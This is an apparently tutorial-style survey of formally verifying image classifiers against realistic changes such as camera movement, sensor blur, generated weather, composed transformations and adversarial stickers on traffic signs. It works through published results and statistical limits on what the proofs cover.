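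Suppose the same camera moves 10 centimetres sideways. An object 10 metres away shifts by 200 × 0.1/10 = 2 pixels, and a wall 40 metres away shifts by 0.5. If the nearer object is a pole, it now covers a different part of the wall and exposes a strip that the first photograph doesn't show. Durand and colleagues assume that no object blocks the view of another in this way, and that the developer has measured and removed the lens distortion. For scenes that are not flat, they point to work by Hanjiang Hu and colleagues, which gives statistical guarantees but requires a point cloud, a three-dimensional measurement of the scene.

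A camera that turns without changing its position is an exception. Every object stays in the same direction from the camera, so nothing behind the pole appears or disappears, and the yaw formula is correct for any scene.

Turning does bring new things into view at the picture's edge. A program has to invent these pixels, for example by making them black or by mirroring the picture. Durand and colleagues tried five ways to do this on CIFAR10, with turns of up to 2.5 degrees. They could prove the property for 34% of the pictures with black edges and 42% with mirrored ones. At 5 degrees, these fell to 7% and 9%. None of the five methods shows what the camera would really see, so the proofs apply to pictures with invented edges, even when the rest of the picture is exact. A developer whose camera records a wider view than the network uses could fill the edge with real pixels.

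### Results for camera movement

The abstract reports a speedup of up to 89% and bounds up to 7% tighter than those of Batten and colleagues. Both figures are for ordinary rotations, because the earlier program could not handle perspective, and each is for a different rotation angle. The table gives the time per picture and the reduction in the area between the bounds.

| Pictures | Rotation | Earlier program | New program | Reduction in area |
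|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5 degrees | 87.6 s | 7.0 s | 0.6% |
| MNIST | 20 degrees | 90.3 s | 36.2 s | 5.6% |
| CIFAR10 | 5 degrees | 910.3 s | 98.7 s | 1.0% |
| CIFAR10 | 20 degrees | 891.0 s | 530.9 s | 7.3% |

The new program is therefore much faster for small rotations and only slightly tighter for large ones. Part of the speedup comes from calculating many pixels in parallel. Durand and colleagues also added some angles that the earlier program omitted when calculating the maximum rate of change. Omitting angles can underestimate this rate and make the resulting bound unsound.

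They then checked networks from the verification competition on 100 pictures from each of three collections. The table shows the percentage of pictures for which they proved that the network's correct answer never changes. GTSRB is the collection of German traffic signs.

| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (tilting sideways), 0 to 5 degrees | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch (turning up or down), 0 to 5 degrees | 5 | 10 | 0 |
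| Yaw, 0 to 5 degrees | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Forward, 0 to 1 metre | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Sideways, 0 to 1 metre | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Vertical, 0 to 1 metre | 53 | 24 | 0 |

The networks did best on roll, which is exactly a rotation of the picture, and on sideways movement. The result for yaw depended strongly on the range. On MNIST, the proportion was 76% for turns of up to 1 degree, 25% for up to 5 degrees and 0% for up to 10 degrees.

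The zeros for traffic signs are alarming, but they don't show that every sign has a harmful camera angle. For these networks, 178 checks ran out of time, and, as with the earlier bounds, some counterexamples may be pictures that no camera movement produces. Black edges probably don't explain the zeros, since mirrored edges did not change the result.

The angles and distances in the table are not properties of a real camera either. There is no recorded focal length for the handwritten digits, so Durand and colleagues chose focal lengths that gave reasonable-looking changes. Their formulas for forward, sideways and vertical movement are for a surface lying on the ground, where sideways movement slants the picture, whereas a road sign facing the camera would only shift. Durand and colleagues also describe the sideways results as slanting, so the lower half of the table seems to treat digits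 and signs as if they lay flat on the ground.

Each row also changes only one aspect of the camera's position. The general formula covers all six at once, but modelling a loose mount that sags and turns at the same time would require a property with several parameters, which is harder to verify.

The case study on runways comes closer to actual use. The classifier detects whether a runway is visible, which helps a pilot choose between continuing the approach and flying another circuit. Its developers had not trained it for robustness. Durand and colleagues certified 16% of the test pictures for camera movements of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of 1 degree.

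The figure for 10 centimetres is surprisingly low. With the focal length in the example above, such a movement shifts an object 500 metres away by only 0.04 pixels. We cannot tell from the percentage alone whether the classifier is extremely sensitive, the bounds were too loose for many of the pictures, or the geometry of the test pictures made the change larger than this estimate.

### Imitating a sensor

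Sometimes the manufacturer of a part has already described how it alters an image. *veriFIRE*, a project of the defence company Elbit Systems and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, uses such a description for an airborne wildfire detector with an infrared sensor. One network picks out suspicious spots. A second network scores each spot from two consecutive images of 25 by 25 pixels, and the system raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold.

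From far away, a new fire is smaller than one pixel. What the sensor records is therefore mostly the blur of its own optics, which spreads the fire's light over about 5 by 5 pixels. Two units of the same model can blur differently because manufacturing is never exact. The property requires an alarm for every permitted combination of four parameters:

- x and y, the position of the fire within the central pixel, each from −0.5 to 0.5;
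- σ, the strength of the blur, within the manufacturing tolerance;
- I, the intensity of the fire, from the weakest that the detector should recognise to an upper limit.

The small network that stands in for the manufacturer's blur function, here called B, turns the four parameters into 25 pixel values. It has 18,521 constants, and the detector has 92,481. The developers joined the two with a fixed layer that inserts the small patch into a recorded background. With b for the background, E_b for this layer, f for the detector and τ for the threshold, the property is

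f(E_b(B(x, y, σ, I))) ≥ τ for all permitted x, y, σ and I

The verifier receives this as a single network with four inputs. The table compares the results with those for a simpler property, under which increasing a fire's intensity by up to a factor of two must not lower the score. That property has one parameter, and a linear layer represents it exactly.

| Property | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample | Out of time |
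|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger fire, no lower score | 1 | 1,134 (56%) | 877 (44%) | 0 |
| Alarm despite blur | 4 | 548 (27%) | 212 (11%) | 1,251 (62%) |

The verifier resolved every intensity check within five minutes. Blur checks had a limit of four hours on a graphics processor, and successful proofs took 2.2 hours on average. The paper's average of 2,188 seconds for all blur checks counts timeouts as zero seconds. If each timeout used the full four hours, the true average is about 11,100 seconds, and the whole experiment took roughly 6,200 hours of computing. The paper also gives two totals for the blur checks, 1,698 and 2,011, but only the second matches the outcomes.

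A counterexample to the blur property is more serious than one in which a stronger fire gets a lower score. The first is a missed fire, while in the second the score may still be high enough for an alarm.

Two comparisons support applying the blur proofs to real sensors. The manufacturer checked its function against laboratory measurements and found the error negligible relative to the sensor's noise. The developers checked B against that function on sample parameters not used in training, and they report an error below the noise floor but give no figure. Neither comparison covers every permitted combination of parameters, so B could be less accurate at an unsampled one. The developers list verifying B itself as future work.

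If they could prove that B never differs from the manufacturer's function by more than η, they could include that error in the property. Each of the 25 pixels could then change independently by up to η, and a proof would cover both B and the manufacturer's function. But the verifier would have to handle 29 inputs instead of 4, and 4 were already too many for most of the backgrounds.

Counterexamples are easier to confirm. A developer can put the four values into the manufacturer's original function, insert the result into the background and run the detector. If the detector still misses the fire, the failure does not come from the imitation.

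### Learning the change from examples

There may be no formula for snow on a road sign, and no manufacturer to ask about it. A developer can instead collect pictures with and without snow and use them to train a generator, a network G(x, d) that turns a picture x into a snowy version. The short list of numbers d selects the version, for example one with more or less snow. In the framework of Pei and colleagues, G is the transformation and d is its parameter.

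*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* calls such networks models of natural variation and covers their use in both training and verification.

The verifier handles the generator in the same way as the blur network. The developer fixes the picture x and joins the generator to the classifier, so that the combined network f(G(x, d)) has only d as its input. The verifier starts with the permitted range of d and computes bounds through both networks. Each network makes the bounds looser, and the generator can be larger than the classifier. Generators often end with an S-shaped function that keeps pixel values within their limits, and the verifier has to enclose this curve with straight lines too.

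If the verifier finds a d for which the classifier outputs "80" instead of "30", the developer has to look at the picture to judge whether the classifier is wrong, because there is no original function to compare with, as there was for the fire detector. If the picture shows a 30 sign with some snow on it, the classifier is wrong. But the generator may have added snow across the number so that it looks like 80, or produced a smear that shows no number, and in those cases the classifier has made no mistake that matters.

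A proof needs the same scrutiny, although it provides no picture to inspect. If the training pictures contained only light snow, the generator may not produce heavy snow for any permitted d. The classifier could then fail in heavy snow even though the property is true.

Some generators produce the whole picture instead of changing a given one. Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, train a variational autoencoder on pictures from a driving simulator. Its encoder compresses a picture into a few numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the picture from them. They group the compressed pictures by steering action, then join the decoder to the steering network and verify, for example, that the network steers left for every point in the "left" region. To include changes in brightness, rotation, shifts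 and motion blur, they retrain the autoencoder with altered pictures added to the training data.

Such a proof covers a photo only if the decoder can produce it. Training makes the reconstructions similar to the originals on average, but does not guarantee that any of them match exactly.

### The fidelity and cost of generated scenes

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) measures how closely such generators match the images they replace, for an aircraft that has to stay on a runway while taxiing and a car that has to brake before an obstacle. The paper's generator, called a world model, draws the scene from the vehicle's state, such as its distance to the obstacle, and from a few physical quantities, such as the lighting. Earlier work used generative adversarial networks (GANs), whose extra inputs are random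 numbers with no physical meaning, so a developer can't say which physical conditions a range of those inputs covers.

The table compares the generators on simulated images that were not in their training data. SSIM measures how similar two images are in structure, and identical images score 1.

| Scene | Generator | Constants | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway, grey-scale | GAN | 2,760,000 | 0.855 |
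| Runway, grey-scale | World model | 231,000 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey-scale | GAN | 430,000 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey-scale | World model | 30,000 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN | 3,860,000 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.823 |

The world models were smaller and more faithful, so a more realistic generator is not always harder to verify. The runway scores are higher partly because the runway is a simple scene, shown in only 8 by 16 pixels, compared with 32 by 32 for the road pictures.

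Akinwande and colleagues divided the possible starting distances and speeds for braking into 10,000 cells. With the grey-scale GAN, their verifier settled all of them in 1,043 hours on a powerful graphics processor, proving 6,536 safe and finding a failure in each of the other 3,464. This result is complete, but it applies to a car whose input images have a similarity of only 0.449 to the simulator's. With the more faithful colour world model, the verifier had settled over 80% of the cells after 550 hours, and the researchers estimate that the whole problem would take about 3,600 hours. These times cover following a moving car through up to 238 steps, so they are not comparable with the time needed to check one photograph.

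The verifier also allows the lighting to change independently at every step, twenty times a second, although the lighting stayed constant throughout each training run. A proof under this assumption still covers constant lighting, but a failure might depend on flicker that doesn't occur on real roads.

Akinwande and colleagues state that their guarantees hold for the system with the generator in place of the camera, and that no formal guarantee connects the two. Their reference images also come from a simulator, so even a perfect similarity score would not show how well the simulator matches a real street.

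### Comparing a modelled change with a photographed one

A developer has to establish that a transformation is realistic separately from the proof, by comparing the images it produces with photographs. For haze, she could photograph a sign in clear weather and again in haze from the same place, then find the haze level at which the formula, applied to the first photograph, most closely matches the second.

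For example, suppose a dark pixel has the value 40 in the clear photograph and 95 in the hazy one, while a bright pixel goes from 220 to 205. With a haze colour of 200, the formula gives 40 + 160ε for the dark pixel and 220 − 20ε for the bright one. No ε fits both pixels. The best compromise is about 0.39, which gives 102.2 and 212.2, so each pixel is off by 7.2 steps. The hazy photograph is therefore not in the transformation set, and a proof for the set doesn't cover it.

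She can combine the haze with a norm ball, so that every pixel may also change by up to 8 steps. The enlarged set contains the hazy photograph if the other pixels fit as well as these two. But because every pixel can now change independently, the property is almost as hard to verify as one for a norm ball alone. The main reason to prefer a more accurate formula, even one with a few more parameters, is that it leaves a smaller error for the norm ball to cover.

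An average similarity score cannot replace this comparison. A 30 sign and an 80 sign differ in only a few pixels, and a generator could blur those while matching the rest of the picture well. A more relevant check is to run the same network on modelled and real pictures and compare its outputs. Akinwande and colleagues made a similar check by comparing the distances a network estimated from generated and simulated pictures of the same situation.

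Either check covers only the photographs the developer took. If she measured the error in light haze on ten mornings, the allowance of 8 steps may be too small for thick haze at dusk, when headlights add a glow that the formula does not include.

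## Which attacks does a proved property leave out?

A classifier may read a stop sign correctly at every permitted angle and at every permitted brightness, and still fail when the picture is both tilted and dark. Separate proofs for angle and brightness don't cover the combination. They also don't cover photographs of a different sign, or kinds of change that the developer never listed, such as a sticker on the sign.

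### Combining changes

To compose two transformations, a program applies one to the result of the other:

T₂(T₁(x; c₁); c₂)

The order in which an attacker applies transformations can change the result. Suppose the letters on a sign have the pixel value 200, their background has 180, and the attacker may halve all values and add 100. If he halves first, the values become 100 and 90, then 200 and 190, and the letters remain visible. If he adds first, both values reach the limit of 255, and halving turns both into 128 after rounding, so the letters disappear. A property for a combination of transformations therefore has to specify one order or cover all of them, and five transformations can be applied in 120 orders.

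A proof for two combined changes covers each change by itself only if the other change's range includes "no change". The smoothing range in VeriVis doesn't, so a proof for smoothing followed by brightening would not cover unsmoothed pictures. The developer would have to check brightening separately.

### Multiplying the lists of settings

To check several transformations together, VeriVis tests every combination of their critical parameter values. Average smoothing has 9 such values, brightness 200 and translation 400, so checking all three together requires 9 × 200 × 400 = 720,000 images per photograph, which takes about 71 minutes at the speed measured for VGG-19. Adding rotations of up to 2 degrees multiplies the number of images by 95,496, and the check would take almost 13 years.

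The pairs cover every combined picture if the program rounds to whole pixels and whole values after each change, and if the list for the later change is complete for every picture that the earlier change produces. A list of brightness shifts meets the second condition because it doesn't depend on the picture's content. The developer would need a new list of interpolated rotations for each smoothed or shifted picture, because that list varies with the content.

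Programs can also combine a shift and a rotation in a single calculation and round only at the end. In the earlier nine-pixel picture, with pixels numbered 1 to 9 from the top left, a shift down by a fifth of a pixel changes nothing after rounding, and neither does a clockwise rotation of 20 degrees. Combined before rounding, they change the middle row from 4 5 6 to 4 5 3. No pair on the lists produces this row, because a rotation that brings pixel 3 into the row also brings in pixel 7 on the other side, and a whole-pixel shift moves pixel 5 away from the centre.

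Pei and colleagues ran combinations of smoothing, brightness and translation on MobileNet with ten photographs. They found more violations than they got by multiplying the separate counts, and concluded that combining changes creates new violations. The conclusion is plausible, but the product is a low bar. On average, 3.7 smoothing settings and 23.2 brightness settings caused violations, and the product is about 86. If a pair failed whenever at least one of its settings failed alone, there would already be roughly

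3.7·200 + 23.2·9 − 3.7·23.2 ≈ 863

violations among the 1,800 pairs, without any interaction between the two changes. For local safety, a better measure would be the number of photographs that pass both separate checks and fail the combined one.

### How accuracy falls as changes accumulate

Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, attacked networks with up to six changes in sequence. Their program searched for the most harmful order and used gradient steps to find harmful settings for the changes. The table shows the accuracy of two ImageNet networks in per cent, and each row adds one change to those above it.

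| Changes the attacker may combine | Standard training | Trained on combinations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 60.0 |
| Hue | 50.9 | 51.0 |
| + saturation | 45.8 | 48.2 |
| + rotation | 33.4 | 44.5 |
| + brightness | 25.8 | 42.2 |
| + contrast | 21.1 | 38.9 |
| + small change to every pixel (L-infinity) | 0.0 | 11.8 |

The two networks are equally accurate under hue changes alone. Training on combinations helps only as the changes accumulate, so a developer who tested only hue would see no reason to prefer the network on the right.

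The order of the changes also affected accuracy. On CIFAR10, a standard network labelled 59.7% of pictures correctly when the five colour, light and rotation changes came in random order, but only 44.2% when the program chose the order. All these accuracies are upper limits on worst-case accuracy, because gradient search often misses harmful rotations and brightness settings.

Proofs that cover combined transformations are harder to find than attacks that use them. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds DeepG's linear-bounds method for graphics processors and reports speedups of up to 526 times. It gives separate formulas for rotation, translation, shear and scaling, and notes that compositions fit the same mathematical framework. However, a verifier that splits each transformation's range into parts must still check every combination of those parts.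 If it needs ten parts for each of these four transformations, it must check 10,000 combinations for all four together.

### Objects that move separately

Even a composed transformation usually applies to the whole image. If a vandal tilts a sign, the street behind it stays upright, so no rotation of the whole image reproduces the attack.

Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, give each object its own transformation. A mask records how much of each pixel belongs to the object, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method moves the object and its mask together, then blends the result with the background:

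new value = mask · object + (1 − mask) · background

For example, if a pixel on the edge of a moved sign has a mask value of 0.25, the sign's value is 40 and the value of the street behind it is 200, the pixel's new value is 0.25·40 + 0.75·200 = 160. The method computes linear bounds on the object's colours and mask, and combines them into bounds on each pixel of the full picture.

Movements can also depend on each other. One test uses a picture of a two-part arm. Turning the upper part also moves the lower part, so the lower part's transformation is its own rotation plus a shift that depends on the upper part's angle.

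Estornell and colleagues tested networks that control simple simulated machines, where each object has a known outline. For a photographed road sign, the developer would have to cut out the sign and fill in the part of the street behind it. A proof would then cover pictures in which part of the background is invented, as the edges are in the proofs for camera movement.

### Stickers with any pattern

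The occlusion property in VeriVis uses one fixed mask, so a proof of it covers a leaf or a lump of mud only to the extent that it looks like that mask. An attacker with a printer can choose the pattern. A colour sticker the size of the mask, 41 by 41 pixels, has 5,043 values, so the number of possible patterns at each position has more than 12,000 digits.

*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) sets out the definition researchers use for the patch threat model. The attacker may change the pixels inside one w by h rectangle in any way, wherever the rectangle lies, but no other pixels. In a related model, based on the L0 norm, the attacker may change any k pixels, which need not touch. A 28 by 28 image of a handwritten digit has 676 positions for a 3 by 3 patch, but about 3 × 10²⁰ ways to choose nine pixels.

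A verifier can check each position of a rectangular patch separately. Each check resembles one for a norm ball, except that only the few pixels inside the patch can change, and they can take any value. Reusing parts of one proof in the next can save time, but Das and colleagues found that the benefit varies widely with the network and its training.

### Proofs against stickers on traffic signs

A developer can change how the system classifies instead of verifying an ordinary network. The defence PatchCleanser (Xiang and colleagues, 2022) covers parts of the picture with black squares and compares the resulting classifications. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies it to German traffic signs. The paper assumes an attacker who adds one square sticker of 5 by 5 pixels to a 32 by 32 picture, or 2.4%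 of its area.

The defence uses 36 masks of 9 by 9 pixels, spaced 5 pixels apart, so at least one mask completely hides any such sticker. It works as follows:

1. Classify the picture 36 times, each time with a different mask. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. If they disagree, take each masked picture whose label is in the minority and add each of the other masks in turn. If its label never changes, return that label.
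3. If no minority label survives, return the majority label.

To certify a photograph without a sticker, the developer classifies it with each mask alone and with each pair of masks, 666 versions in all. If all 666 labels are correct, no permitted sticker can change the final answer. Whatever the sticker shows, one mask hides it, and the masked picture is then identical to a masked version of the clean photograph. Its label is therefore correct and stays correct when the program adds any other mask. A masked picture with a wrong label gets the correct label when the program adds the mask that hides the sticker, so the wrong label cannot pass step 2. The program therefore returns the correct label, either as the majority label or as a minority label that passes step 2.

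The table gives percentage accuracies on 2,000 test pictures. "Mask-aware" training uses pictures with pairs of the defence's own masks on them, placed more often near the centre.

| Network and training | Clean, no defence | Clean, defended | Certified | Sticker, no defence | Sticker, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, normal | 97.9 | 93.8 | 1.7 | 76.1 | 72.8 |
| Small network, mask-aware | 97.3 | 93.2 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 80.9 |
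| ResNet-50, normal | 99.2 | 96.1 | 4.8 | 76.6 | 74.6 |
| ResNet-50, mask-aware | 97.9 | 93.7 | 60.0 | 80.7 | 85.7 |

With normal training, the defence certified almost nothing and slightly reduced accuracy under attack. The attacker's sticker covers 25 pixels, but two of the defence's masks can cover 162, including the digits that distinguish a 30 sign from an 80 sign. On the normally trained small network, a single mask near the border caused about 3% errors, while one over the centre caused 50 to 59%. The defence certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs.

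The best network's certified accuracy of 60.0% is a lower limit on its accuracy against the worst sticker, while 85.7% is its accuracy against one particular attack. Saxena and colleagues designed the stickers, at random positions, to fool the undefended network, so an attack designed against the defence itself could succeed more often. They also inserted the stickers digitally. The certificate doesn't cover two stickers on opposite sides of a sign, a larger sticker, or a shiny one whose glare spreads beyond its edge.

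### Verifying an ordinary network against patches

Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, try to avoid a separate calculation for each position. They divide the picture into groups of four pixels and let the attacker change at most k groups, each by an L2 distance of at most ε. Their verifier replaces this with a simpler limit on the total:

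sum of the L2 changes in all groups ≤ k·ε

This is an over-approximation, because it also allows changes spread thinly over many groups, which no patch attacker could make.

With k = 1 and ε = 0.1, the method proved the property for 91 of 100 handwritten digits on a network with two layers of 20 neurons that was trained against attacks. The best of three existing verifiers proved it for 70. On a normally trained network with three layers of 100 neurons, the method proved it for 69% of digits, while two existing verifiers proved it for 84%.

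The 91% doesn't mean that the network withstands stickers. With pixel values from 0 to 1, turning four white pixels black is an L2 change of 2, twenty times the budget. A 2-by-2-pixel sticker can also overlap four of the fixed groups, which k = 1 doesn't allow. Each proof rules out only one chosen wrong label. Nakagawa and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed groups may not match real patches, and leave larger images and modern networks to future work.

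### Changes that nobody listed

Developers can specify combinations and stickers, but not a change that nobody has thought of. A common response is to train against several kinds of change in the hope of covering most of what will happen. Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh did this in 2019, and Hsiung and colleagues later extended the idea to changes applied in sequence.

The table shows the gains and losses from their training on CIFAR10, in per cent. All three networks are of the same type, and the program set the order of the changes.

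| Training | Unchanged | Five changes combined | Five changes plus L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2 | 44.2 | 0.0 |
| L-infinity only | 87.0 | 21.3 | 3.7 |
| All six changes | 82.1 | 66.6 | 21.8 |

Training on all six changes gave much better results under attack, but accuracy on ordinary pictures was 13 percentage points lower than with standard training. The attacks used the same six changes as the training, so the results don't show how the network would perform under other changes.

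To measure how well a classifier handles unforeseen attacks, researchers have to test it on image changes that they left out of its training. Hsiung and colleagues describe a 2019 benchmark by Daniel Kang and colleagues that does this with simulated fog, snow, JPEG compression and other effects.

Simulated effects are also an imperfect substitute for unexpected real ones. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* cites research that found only a weak correlation between robustness to synthetic damage and robustness to natural changes in pictures. It also cites later work that found a much stronger correlation when researchers tested a broad range of synthetic damage. Testing ten very different effects that the property omits is therefore probably more informative than testing ten kinds of blur.

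A system proved robust to one kind of change can become less robust to others. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) strengthens perceptual hashes, the short fingerprints platforms use to recognise known pictures, against small pixel changes. The original hashes generally withstood ordinary image transformations well, but with the defence, one became noticeably weaker, particularly under cropping and rotation, and another became more sensitive to geometric changes. The certificates remained valid because they covered only pixel changes within a norm budget, so they don't cover someone cropping a forbidden picture before uploading it.

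A developer can limit such surprises by testing the classifier on a fixed set of omitted transformations before and after adding each defence, and by extending the list of transformations whenever a new one causes a failure.

### Photographs that nobody tested

To draw conclusions from local proofs about other photographs, the developer needs statistics. Suppose she picks 100 photographs at random, checks each one completely and finds no violation. If a share p of all such photographs were unsafe, the probability of picking 100 safe ones would be (1 − p)^100. This probability is 5% when

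p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295

She can therefore be 95% confident that at most about 3% of the photographs are unsafe. Doubling the number of photographs roughly halves this limit.

| Photographs checked, no violation | Unsafe share is at most (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

Ten photographs, the number in most of the VeriVis experiments, would allow only a very weak conclusion even if all of them had passed.

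The calculation assumes that the developer picked the tested photographs independently and that future photographs will come from the same source. A hundred frames from a drive past five signs are closer to five independent photographs than to a hundred, and the limit for five is 45%. A limit calculated from photographs of Munich in summer does not apply to Oslo in winter. An attacker who chooses the starting picture also breaks the assumption, because he will look for the unsafe 3%.

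The developer also has to keep the test photographs out of the training data. If she retrains the network on the violations she found and then rechecks the same 100 photographs, finding no violations proves the property for those photographs but no longer supports the 3% limit. Testing several properties also weakens the conclusion. With twelve, she has to raise each limit from 3% to about 5.3% to be 95% confident that all the limits hold.

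Real results usually include some failures. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports checks on the first 100 correctly classified test pictures for each kind of change, with 20 minutes allowed per picture. For shear, the verifier certified 76 pictures at a strength of 0.1 and 4 at 0.2. If these 100 can be treated as a random sample, up to about 32% of correctly classified pictures might lack a certificate at the lower strength. Some of those may still be safe, since the verifier can run out of time before proving it. The sample also leaves out pictures that the network already misclassifies. If a network labels 90% of pictures correctly and at most 3% of those are unsafe, it is both correct and safe on at least about 87% of all pictures.

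### Attackers who change their method

A developer can reply to all these gaps that a narrow proof still rules out a known failure. This is a good answer for weather and faulty equipment, which don't change in response to the proof. Proving that a classifier can read signs through thin haze doesn't make the haze thicker, and proving that it tolerates a loose camera mount doesn't make other faults more likely. Each proof removes some accidents and causes none, provided the network hasn't become worse at anything else.

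If tilting the sign no longer works, an attacker can try a sticker, so the proof helps only to the extent that the sticker is harder to make, more noticeable or less reliable. It may well be harder to make, since anyone can tilt a sign, while Saxena and colleagues computed their stickers in 100 steps with full access to the network. A proof against tilting and dimming could therefore stop an attacker who knows nothing about machine learning. But if somebody publishes a pattern that works on many pictures, other attackers can use it without that expertise. Saxena and colleagues point out that researchers introduced universal, printable patches years ago.

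It makes sense to start with the easiest attacks and the most common accidents, and to measure how much accuracy each defence loses on ordinary pictures. For example, the normally trained ResNet-50 without the sticker defence was 99.2% accurate on clean signs and 76.6% accurate on signs with stickers, while the mask-aware network with the defence scored 93.7% and 85.7%. The defended system makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than about 38% of the signs it sees carry such a sticker. That threshold falls to about 8% against an attacker who always fools the undefended network and fools the defended one on every picture without a certificate. Most roads have far fewer doctored signs than that, so the defence is worthwhile there only if a mistake on a doctored sign does much more harm than a mistake on an ordinary sign.
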